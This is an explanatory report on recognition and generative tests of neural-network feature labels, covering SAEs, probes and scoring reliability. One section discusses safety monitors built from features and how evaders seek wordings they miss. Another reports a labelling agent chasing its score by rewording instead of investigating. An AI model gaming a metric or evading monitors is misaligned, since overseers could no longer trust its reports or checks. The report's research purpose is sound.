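# Generative and recognition tests of whether an explanation of a model is correct

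## What the two tests ask

Researchers who study neural networks often explain a model's behaviour in words, for example by writing that a certain neuron responds to dates, or that a chatbot refused a question because it mentioned a weapon. Two kinds of test check whether such an explanation is correct. In a *recognition test*, a judge (a person or a language model) receives the explanation and a set of recorded cases, and picks out the cases that show the behaviour. In a *generative test*, a writer, usually another language model, receives only the explanation and produces new inputs that fit it. The researchers then measure whether the model shows the behaviour on those inputs.

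Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the internal parts of language models, describes part number 24625 of Qwen3-4B, an open model made by Alibaba, as a detector of English negative contractions using "n't". Suppose a judge gets this label and twenty sentences of ordinary text, ten that activate the detector and ten random ones. Nearly all of the first ten contain "can't", and few of the random ones contain any "n't" contraction, so the judge sorts almost every sentence correctly and the label passes. A writer working from the same label would soon produce sentences with "won't" and "don't". Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, ran new text with those two words through the model and measured no activation; only "can't" activated the detector. The label was too broad, but the judge had little chance to notice because the activating sentences contained few contractions other than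 "can't".

Han and colleagues tested four layers of the model, sampled ten parts from each, and reported one average score per layer. In the layer that holds number 24625, a judge's predictions from Neuronpedia's labels correlated at 0.65 with the true activations, while sentences written from the labels succeeded 9% of the time. That success rate is low, although it can't be subtracted from the correlation because the two are on different scales.

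### Four things to explain

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a model takes in words, works on them as long lists of numbers, and produces words again. These numbers are the model's activations. A neuron is one position in such a list, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count it as firing when its value is positive. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated things, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

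To get units that are easier to describe, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations. Its first half turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, with every negative value set to zero. Its second half rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of f is a feature, and an SAE may have 16,000 features or many more. Nobody decides in advance what a feature will stand for, so a language model is given the texts that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short label for what they have in common. Han and colleagues note that many SAE features are still polysemantic, so a single label may leave out much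 of what a feature responds to. The rest of this report uses "feature" for neurons as well, since the tests treat them alike.

To build a probe, researchers first choose a concept, then collect activations on examples with and without it and fit a simple classifier to tell them apart. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this for harmful and harmless requests in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. The explanation to test is that the probe detects the chosen concept rather than something else that happened to accompany it in the training examples.

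A model can also explain its own answer, for instance by saying that it turned down a loan application because the applicant's income was too low. Feldhus and Kopf observe that such self-explanations are more plausible to readers than other kinds, but are not guaranteed to describe what the model actually did.

The last case is a reward model, which scores or ranks responses so that developers can use the scores to train other models. Its explanation is a rationale, the stated reason why it preferred one response to another, such as that the better one was shorter or admitted a doubt. If the rationale is wrong, the developers are training their model towards something they have not identified. It can also be hard to tell from feature labels what such a preference is based on. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) studies LLM judges, which are language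 models that grade text, and covers 140 features that separated high-scoring from low-scoring summaries. Neuronpedia had labels for 113 of them. 36 of those labels were about numbers or quantities and 21 were about code or markup, which have little to do with the quality of a summary. We can't tell from the labels alone whether they are wrong or whether features that respond to numbers carry information about quality after all.

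### Definitions

Let A be the event that the behaviour occurs: the feature fires, the probe detects the concept, the model gives the answer, or the reward model prefers the response. Let C be the event that the explanation's description holds, for example that a sentence contains a contraction ending in "n't".

A recognition test samples recorded cases with and without the behaviour A, and measures how well the description C separates them. In its simplest form, it compares P(C | A), the share of cases with the behaviour that fit the description, with P(C | not A), the share of cases without the behaviour that fit it anyway. For a good explanation, the first is high and the second is low. Some judges predict a degree of activation instead of answering yes or no, which changes the scoring rule but not the comparison.

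In a generative test, a writer is told to produce inputs that satisfy C, and the test measures P(A | C), the share of those inputs on which the behaviour occurs. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), the writer sees only a feature's label and produces ten sentences. A sentence counts as a success if the feature's activation exceeds half of its recorded maximum, and the share of successes is the label's generative accuracy. *CoSy* (2024) applies the idea to neurons in image models. It compares a neuron's response to images generated from the label with its response to natural images of random concepts. Without this comparison, a neuron that fires on almost everything would pass under any label.

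The tests differ in the direction of the conditional probability and in the source of the inputs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give an example in which only the direction differs. It has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the three pets. Four candidate labels score as follows.

| Label | P(C given A) | P(A given C) |
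|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the pictures that fire the neuron cannot tell "animal" from the correct label, "pet". Someone who looks only at pictures that fit the label cannot tell "dog" from "pet". A recognition test has some protection against "animal", because it also includes cases where the neuron did not fire, and the bear, the monkey and the flamingo fit that label too. The protection depends on what those cases are, though. If they were all pictures of chairs and bridges, "animal" would pass. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column recall and the second precision, and warn that the two names change places when one treats the neuron as a classifier for the concept. The conditional probabilities avoid the confusion.)

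A corpus contains recorded cases in whatever proportions people happened to write them, while the inputs a writer produces depend on its instructions and habits. P(A | C) therefore depends on the writer. If the writer put "can't" in every second sentence, the Qwen label would have a generative accuracy of about 50%, and if the writer never used the word, the accuracy would be roughly zero.

The direction of a test and the source of its text usually go together, but not always. For example, a researcher can search a corpus for text that fits a label and count how often the feature fires on it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both directions and used a different source for each. For P(A | C), they had a language model list words and phrases that fit a neuron's label and put them into new sentences. For P(C | A),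 they searched a large corpus for text that fired the neuron and checked whether it fit the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday evening, but it did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, and it did fire on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across 300 neurons, P(A | C) averaged 0.64 and P(C | A) averaged 0.50. These neurons' labels had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier recognition test, so a high score on that test had not ruled out frequent errors in either direction.

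### Borderline cases

Han and colleagues score their judge on held-out text, separate from the examples used to write the label. This catches a label that fits only those examples. But the held-out sentences are still recorded text from the same kind of collection, and the researchers select them by how strongly they activate the feature, so this is also a recognition test.

Researchers often test a model's self-explanations with a mix of the two tests. They write new questions, show a judge the model's explanation of an earlier answer, and have the judge predict how the model will answer the new questions. The inputs are new, as in a generative test, but the judge only predicts answers to questions someone else wrote. The result depends on who wrote those questions and how much they differ from the original.

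Steering is a different kind of check because it tests how a feature affects the rest of the computation. Researchers add the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and look at what the model then writes, so the procedure generates outputs rather than inputs. Feldhus and Kopf put such output-based checks in a separate family. Huang and colleagues also keep interventions separate from their other measurements. They take a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace a neuron's value with the one it has on a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. A neuron could fire on every year in the corpus even if replacing its value doesn't change the answer. "Years" would then correctly describe what activates the neuron without explaining its effect on the output.

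A test can also generate inputs without an explanation. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) show a writer some texts that fire a feature, ask for similar ones, and record the share on which the feature fires again, which they call feature sensitivity. Sensitivity is a property of the feature and does not measure the accuracy of a label, but it helps in interpreting a failed generative test. When a writer works from a label, the test may fail because the label is bad or because the feature fires inconsistently on texts of the same kind.

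### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a theory gains more support from predicting new facts than from accommodating known ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute from the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that the timing itself adds nothing, and that the extra support comes from the other grounds people usually have when they propose a hypothesis before seeing the data. In Patrick Maher's thought experiment, one person sees 99 coin tosses, recites them and predicts the hundredth, while another predicts all hundred beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would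 trust the second person's last prediction more, and Maher's explanation is that the run of successes is evidence of a reliable method. Other philosophers ask whether anyone used a fact to build the theory, rather than when the fact became known, and call a fact that nobody used "use-novel". On this view, held-out sentences are as novel for a label as freshly written ones, so novelty alone gives no reason to prefer a generative test. The better reason is that a writer can supply inputs, such as "won't" for the Qwen label, that may barely appear in a small recorded sample.

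### When a label serves as a monitor

Tian and colleagues give the example of an SAE feature that fires only on "harmful requests". Suppose a company uses this feature as a monitor that raises an alarm each time it fires. P(C | A) is then the share of alarms that are justified, and P(A | C) is the share of harmful requests that the monitor catches. The examples that fire the feature are evidence only about P(C | A). If the feature fires on requests about explosives but misses requests about fraud, every example on its page will be a harmful request, and a judge will find the label apt. The company will not learn that the monitor misses fraud until someone writes a fraudulent request and tests it.

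Tian and colleagues examined an SAE for Google's model Gemma 2 2B and found 1,347 features that scored 0.9 or more on an automated recognition test. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts that resembled their known triggers, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. That is a small minority, but the researchers had already excluded almost four-fifths of their initial 10,000 features for firing too rarely or failing to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. An average over ordinary features is also only partly reassuring for a safety monitor, since people who want to get past it will look for the wordings it misses.

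In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on this same task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The SAEs did worse than plain linear probes. Other researchers use feature labels but rely on them little. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of tool use by AI agents, uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only to cross-check the researchers' own labels, and uses those labels only as brief aids to the reader.

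## Checking a feature label against recorded text

Most published scores for feature labels come from recognition tests. These need only stored text and a language model to act as judge, so researchers can run them on thousands of features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues applied a common form of the test to two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. The steps are roughly these:

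1. Run the model over a corpus and record the feature's activation on every token (a word or a piece of a word). Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each.
2. Take some passages that fire the feature, usually the ten with the highest activations, and have a language model write the label from them.
3. Hold back other passages that fire the feature, so that the labelling model never sees them. These are the positives.
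4. Choose negatives, which are passages on which the feature does not fire. Ten random ones are a common choice.
5. Give the judge the label and a mix of positives and negatives, and compare its answers with the recorded activations.

Researchers vary the second step most. EleutherAI, the research group that developed much of the software for these tests, tried a version in which the labelling model first lists up to five interesting tokens, notes what the passages share, and lists the tokens that the neuron makes more likely in the output. It then writes the label.

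### Four scores

**Simulation.** The judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Let aᵢ be the true activation on token i and pᵢ the prediction, with i running over all tokens of all passages, and let ā and p̄ be the two averages. The score is the correlation

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score about 0. The judge's predictions need not match the units of the recorded values, because multiplying them all by a positive number leaves r unchanged.

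**Detection.** The judge reads whole passages and answers yes or no: does this one fit the label? The score is the balanced accuracy,

½ [P(yes | positive) + P(no | negative)]

so guessing gives 0.5 however many negatives there are. Some researchers report the AUC instead, the probability that a random positive gets a higher prediction than a random negative, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no answers the two numbers are the same.

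In **fuzzing**, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens are what the label describes. It uses the same formula as detection. A judge can often pass detection by recognising the topic of a passage, whereas fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right words.

**Purity.** Here the judge does not predict the feature at all. It rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly the passage expresses the label's concept, and the researchers discard the 1s and rank the rest by the feature's activation. If K passages express the concept and they stand at ranks k₁ to k_K, the score is the average precision,

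AP = (1/K) (1/k₁ + 2/k₂ + … + K/k_K)

Purity is a score from FADE, a 2025 framework for separating the ways a label can fail. If three passages fit the label and they rank 1st, 2nd and 4th by how strongly they activate the feature, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. A low purity means that unrelated passages activate the feature just as strongly.

### The 2023 labels and what they missed

Simulation is the oldest of the four. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote labels for some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predicted the neurons' activations from those labels. About 1,700 of the neurons scored 0.8 or more.

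Huang and colleagues drew the 300 neurons they checked from these neurons. They combined the two error rates in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of P(A | C) and P(C | A), which is high only if both are. The average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels did carry information, but among these 300 neurons the simulation score did not predict which labels were better (its correlation with F1 was −0.1). Fitting a small classifier to the neuron's activation raised the average F1 to 0.60. Using sixteen neurons with similar labels raised it to 0.73, but sixteen random neurons reached 0.69 with the same method, so most of that gain came from the classifier.

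Such labels scored well because Bills and colleagues computed each score on only ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the mistake only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the test would miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time.

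Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values, as in the example of the year after 2023, on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense or naming a capital. When they swapped neurons whose labels mentioned the concept a task depends on, the output changed as expected about as often as with random neurons. Only the labels about numbers did better. Neurons picked by directly measuring how well their activation tracked the concept had much larger effects, so the layers did contain relevant neurons, but the labels were a poor guide to them. Even with these neurons, the researchers had to swap hundreds at a time to change the output, and they found no task on which changing a single one was enough.

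### Labels that are too broad

The "2001" example is one case of a general weakness, and Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for it. Both start from a correct label, written as a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing-label check removes a random half of the inputs to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-label check adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound metric should score the altered label lower. A metric passes a check if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The table gives the percentage of neurons with such a drop for some of the 18 metrics, averaged over real neurons in image and language models.

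| Metric | Score drops when half the labels are missing | Score drops when labels are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| P(C given A) | 99% | 0% |
| P(A given C) | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Five metrics passed: F1, uniformly sampled correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the overlap of the two lists divided by their union. Plain accuracy and rank correlation failed both checks.

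The failures occur mostly because features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 10 passages out of 10,000, and someone widens its correct label so that it fits 10 more. The feature doesn't fire on half of the passages that now fit the label, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the 10 mistakes are a tiny fraction of the 9,990 passages on which the feature doesn't fire. The problem largely disappears for neurons that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, but SAE features are designed to fire rarely.

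Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy or AUC, and simulation, as Bills and colleagues ran it, uses the most strongly activating inputs and random ones. So all three can give a high score to a label that is much too broad. Purity is more reliable because it corresponds to a metric that passed both checks on real neurons and failed on simulated ones only when the neuron fired on exactly half of the inputs.

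In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct label they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 on a uniform sample and 0.66 on a mix of the strongest and random inputs. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80.

A small uniform sample may contain no positives for a rare feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in ten thousand. Twenty random passages of 32 tokens would contain neither about 94% of the time, leaving the judge nothing to recognise. Researchers pick out the passages where the feature fires most strongly because a uniform sample has to be very large to work.

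### Choosing the passages and the judge

Choosing harder negatives is an easier remedy. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for passages that closely resemble the ones that fire the feature but do not fire it. They find that these refute wrong labels more effectively than the usual negatives, and that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad. For the Qwen feature that fires on "can't", a close negative would be a recorded sentence with "won't". A judge using the label about contractions would predict that the feature fires on this sentence, and the recorded activations would contradict that prediction. Close negatives therefore let a recognition test include some of the cases that a writer would invent when measuring generative accuracy, as long as the corpus contains them.

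The choice of positive passages also matters, because the passages that activate a feature most strongly usually show the clearest pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured this with a recognition test that uses no label. They show a judge five passages, four that activate a feature at a similar strength and one that does not activate it, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Human judges chose correctly 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the feature's strongest tenth. Using only the strongest passages therefore makes the test easier and leaves most of the feature's behaviour unexamined.

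The choice of passages also affects the labels. In earlier experiments that van der Ben and colleagues survey, labels written from the strongest passages were short and specific but missed part of what activated the feature. Labels written from passages spread evenly over the range of activations covered more but were sometimes too broad.

Small models make poor judges. On Paulo and Belrose's task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for 56 features correlated at 0.84 with a human's, compared with 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder only 27% of the time. Even a good judge has to interpret ambiguous labels. Huang and colleagues mention the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. Over 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify how close the relation must be.

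### How much the scores depend on the run

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE architectures, the different designs for keeping most features at zero. That only makes sense if a feature gets about the same score each time someone tests it. Van der Ben and colleagues changed one choice at a time and scored the same features again. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation,

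ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features is how much one feature's score moves from run to run. They call 0.75 or more good and anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell in the table gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
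| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on scores, except in fuzzing, but the same model wrote the paraphrases and served as the judge, which may make these results look better than they are. Drawing a different ten examples from the feature's hundred strongest passages changed scores a great deal. For one feature of Pythia-160M, five draws produced nearly identical labels, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while detection stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attributed the variation to the passages used for scoring. The average simulation score over all features also varied, from 0.52 on one draw to −0.12 on another.

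They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each of the four choices in the table and how much from the SAE's architecture. Architecture accounted for 3% or less of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus-8B. When two papers report different scores for two architectures, the difference may well come from the passages each happened to sample.

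Some of this disagreement may be harmless. A feature that responds to program code should score differently on Wikipedia, so a low ICC across corpora need not be noise, although agreement was also poor between two collections of general web text. The ICC is also low when features have similar scores. Pythia's detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 to 0.06 on any one draw, so small changes could reorder the features. Even so, the scores are unreliable for picking out the best features, because the top ten on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. The experiments used a single judge, Gemini Flash, and one layer of each model, and they tested whether the scores are repeatable, not whether they are correct.

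### Scoring well without the label

A study of this kind cannot find a flaw present in every run, because it adds no variation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws by asking how well a simple rule could score without using the label or the text.

Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing tests. For the SAE on GPT-2 small that Chen studied, a typical test has twenty passages that activate the feature (positives) and five that do not (negatives), all with some tokens marked. In a positive, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In a negative, it marks tokens at random, and the number of marks is the average number of active tokens in the positives, including faint ones, rounded up. For example, if a feature fires strongly on "Paris" and faintly on the two words beside it, the positive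 gets one mark, and negatives based on passages like it get three. Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, positives had 1.9 marks on average and negatives had 3.6.

A rule that counts the marks in each item, and answers "no" when the count matches the one used for negatives, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that judged the same items, and were given the label, reached 0.838. In one test, every negative had two marks and every positive had one, so the rule got all 25 items right.

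Chen had to supply the number of marks in the negatives for this rule to work. A variant that doesn't need this number answers "no" to the passages with the most marks in a test and "yes" to the others. It scored 0.905. On 500 further features, in a test that Chen registered in advance, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of tests from another model, Gemma 2 2B, the results were too uncertain to show which did better. Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software. The rebuilt tests reproduced the stored order of the items, which is good evidence that they are correct.

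Simulation has a similar flaw when it uses Neuronpedia's stored passages. The site cuts them to 17 tokens around the token with the highest activation, which is the ninth token in 91% of them. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73, higher than most judges achieve with a label.

The judges were not necessarily counting marks. Chen gave the negatives the same pattern of marks as the positives, which lowered the counting rule's score to 0.499, and had Llama 3.1 70B judge the items again. Its score changed by 0.001. Since the marks no longer distinguished positives from negatives, its score of 0.86 must have come from the text and the label. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied somewhat on position. It accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, though those passages may be harder to judge.

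To see whether a judge uses the label at all, Chen built a cleaner simulation test for 49 features. It uses 64-token windows of ordinary web text. Half are cut so that the feature's peak falls at a random position, and the other half are chosen at random. The middle-token rule scores 0.003 on these windows. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct label and 0.013 when given another feature's label. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019. Only the label changes between the two conditions, so the difference must come from the label. The scores with the correct label are modest, and much lower than the 0.73 that the middle-token rule gets on the stored passages.

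The flaws inflate scores, but Chen did not show that they put features or SAEs in the wrong order in published comparisons. Jev's scores on the stored passages and on the clean windows ranked the features fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and removing the telltale marks hardly changed the one published gap between two SAEs that Chen could retest. However, the check on rankings was weak. When Chen planted a position cue in half of the features, the check missed it in all 200 attempts. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the label.

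Even when a judge uses the label, a recognition test can confirm only that the label fits the feature. The feature itself may not reflect anything in the model's computation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are fixed at random values. According to Chen, SAEs with random directions score close to trained ones. The paper also tests four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for 71% of the variance in the data.

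### Labels written by experts

If the scores measured the quality of labels, labels that people wrote carefully should score well. In a 2026 comparison, Parkhamchuk and Payne first reviewed 50 labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, had written for features of Gemma 2 2B, and judged 19 inadequate. Seven covered the wrong range of inputs, seven described the input when the feature was about the next word, two were false, and three were unclear or too long. They then built an agent that could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its label. They also asked interpretability researchers to write labels using the tools on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the judging, and 27 features had labels from Delphi, the agent and the researchers.

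| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne summarize these results as 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is a detection score and the other two are averages. The experts trail by about 14 to 16 points on average score and by 23 to 27 points on detection.

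They suggest that the features themselves may limit how high the scores can go. More than 98% of a feature's activations lie below its strongest range, and these weaker activations look much noisier, so an accurate label needs qualifications that a judge finds hard to apply. They call their result weak evidence that the SAE limits the scores more than the labelling method does. Paulo and Belrose's results are partly consistent with this. Human judges working without labels found the intruder more than 80% of the time for a third of the features and less than 30% of the time for one in seven, so some features are hard to recognise however they are described.

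But the experts did worse than Delphi on the same features, which a ceiling set by the features cannot explain. One of these features fires on "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Delphi's score shows that nearly all the positives contained "so far" and hardly any negatives did. Those positives also fit the expert's label, and random negatives would seldom contain "thus far" or "to date". A careful reader should have scored almost equally well with either label, so the judge probably misapplied the longer one. The embedding scores are consistent with this explanation. They compare the label with the passages by the similarity of their numerical representations, without asking a judge to follow instructions, and the experts' labels come within two points of the others. The gap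 may also be small because this score is too coarse to tell good labels from better ones.

Another expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. Delphi's label described the input instead and scored 85.5%, while the expert's scored 55%. If the expert is right, the judge gave the higher score to the label that was less useful for understanding the model. However, the claim that the experts' labels are better depends on Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria, which the experts wrote their labels to meet.

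The agent had tools for finding features of this kind but seldom used them because doing so did not raise its score. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then spent 45 attempts rewording the label to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script beat both by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring label.

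## Checking a feature label by writing new inputs from it

Recognition tests can only use text that somebody has already recorded. A generative test of a feature label avoids this limit, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Give the writer the label and nothing else. It sees no activations and no passages that fired the feature.
2. Have it write several inputs that fit the label. *SAEExplainer* uses ten sentences of 15 to 30 words, with instructions to vary the subjects, contexts and phrasing.
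3. Choose controls, which are inputs that should not fire the feature. The writer can produce these too, or researchers can take random text from a corpus.
4. Run everything through the model and record the feature's activation on each token.
5. Keep the highest activation in each input. A feature for "can't" should fire on one word of a sentence, so an average over all the words would mostly reflect the sentence's length.
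6. Compute a score.

Unlike in a recognition test, inputs written to fit the label can show by themselves that it is too broad, because the feature won't fire on some of them. Researchers need control inputs mainly to catch features that fire on almost anything, and unrelated text is enough for that.

### Three scoring rules

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use the loosest rule in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The writer produces five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the label passes if the first five have a higher mean activation. The score is the percentage of labels that pass.

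Han and colleagues used generative accuracy for their labels. This measure is stricter because a sentence counts only if the feature's activation on it exceeds half the feature's recorded maximum.

A third approach measures how well the activations separate the written inputs from the controls. *CoSy* uses the AUC, which here is how often the written input has the higher activation when each written input is paired with each control. Some researchers convert this to the Gini coefficient, 2·AUC − 1, so that chance performance scores 0 instead of 0.5.

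Suppose a feature's recorded maximum is 80. Five sentences written from its label reach 0, 0, 6, 10 and 50, and five neutral sentences all stay at 0. The label passes the comparison of means, 13.2 to 0. Its generative accuracy is only 20%, because one sentence in five exceeds 40, half the recorded maximum. Its AUC is 0.8 if ties count half and 0.6 if they count nothing, as in *CoSy*. SAE features are exactly zero on most text, so how ties are counted matters more for them than for neurons in image models. If all five sentences written from the label had reached only 1, the AUC would be 1 and the generative accuracy 0%.

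In June 2026, *SAEExplainer* applied two of these rules to Neuronpedia's default labels for 300 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The labels' generative accuracy was 21%, while 63% of them passed the comparison of means. This gap is not surprising, because one success in five sentences is enough to raise the mean. If every sentence had a 21% chance of firing the feature and neutral sentences never fired it, at least one of the five sentences would succeed 1 − 0.79⁵ = 69% of the time. Real labels vary from almost always succeeding to never succeeding, which lowers this figure, but activations below half the maximum raise it again.

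The two scores also came from different sentences. For the comparison of means, the writer's instructions were to use the label's own words and take them literally. For generative accuracy, the instructions were to test different variations of the pattern, which is harder.

Passing the comparison of means shows little more than that the label is related to the feature. If the feature fires weakly on all sorts of text, even a useless label will pass about half the time, because the five supposedly activating sentences will have the higher mean by chance. Generative accuracy, by contrast, can be too strict. Most of a feature's activations are far below its maximum, so a sentence that activates the feature at its usual strength may count as a failure. The recorded maximum can also only rise as researchers search more text, so the same label's generative accuracy can only fall.

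### How much ten sentences can show

With N independent sentences and a true success rate p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/N). For ten sentences and a rate of 50%, that is 16 percentage points. The exact 95% confidence intervals are wide:

| Successes out of 10 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

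A label with two successes could easily be as good as one with five. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 sentences.

Ten sentences from one writer usually provide less evidence about a label than ten independent ones. If the label is ambiguous and the writer picks one reading, all ten will succeed or fail together. If the outcomes have correlation ρ, N sentences carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten sentences are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. Sentences from a second writer, or from a second request with different wording, would add more information than another ten from the same writer and request.

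Averages over many features vary less. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.21 have a variance of at most 0.21 × 0.79, so the standard error of the mean over 300 features is at most 2.4 percentage points. Chance cannot explain the gap between 21% and 63%. With ten features per layer, the number that Han and colleagues sampled, the standard error could be as high as 13 points.

### Images drawn from a label

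*CoSy* extended the generative test to image models in 2024. It generates pictures from the label and uses natural photographs as controls. Besides the AUC, it reports the feature's mean activation on the generated pictures minus its mean activation on the photographs, divided by the standard deviation on the photographs.

The method was tested on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each one stands for a category such as "coffee mug". Across four networks, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. This is an easy case, since an image model can draw a coffee mug and developers trained the neuron to recognise one.

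Hidden neurons are harder cases. In tests on 50 from each of six networks, the labelling programs INVERT and CLIP-Dissect had average scores between 0.73 and 0.96. A third program, MILAN, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, but it often produced labels that an image model has trouble drawing, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". Its low scores therefore don't show how many of its labels were wrong.

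*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to find labels. The program starts with ten category names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. A language model proposes a new label based on the names and their scores, and an image model generates five pictures of it. The new label's score is the neuron's mean activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels, and the program returns the label with the highest score. For one neuron, the list contained "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the program arrived at "weightlifting".

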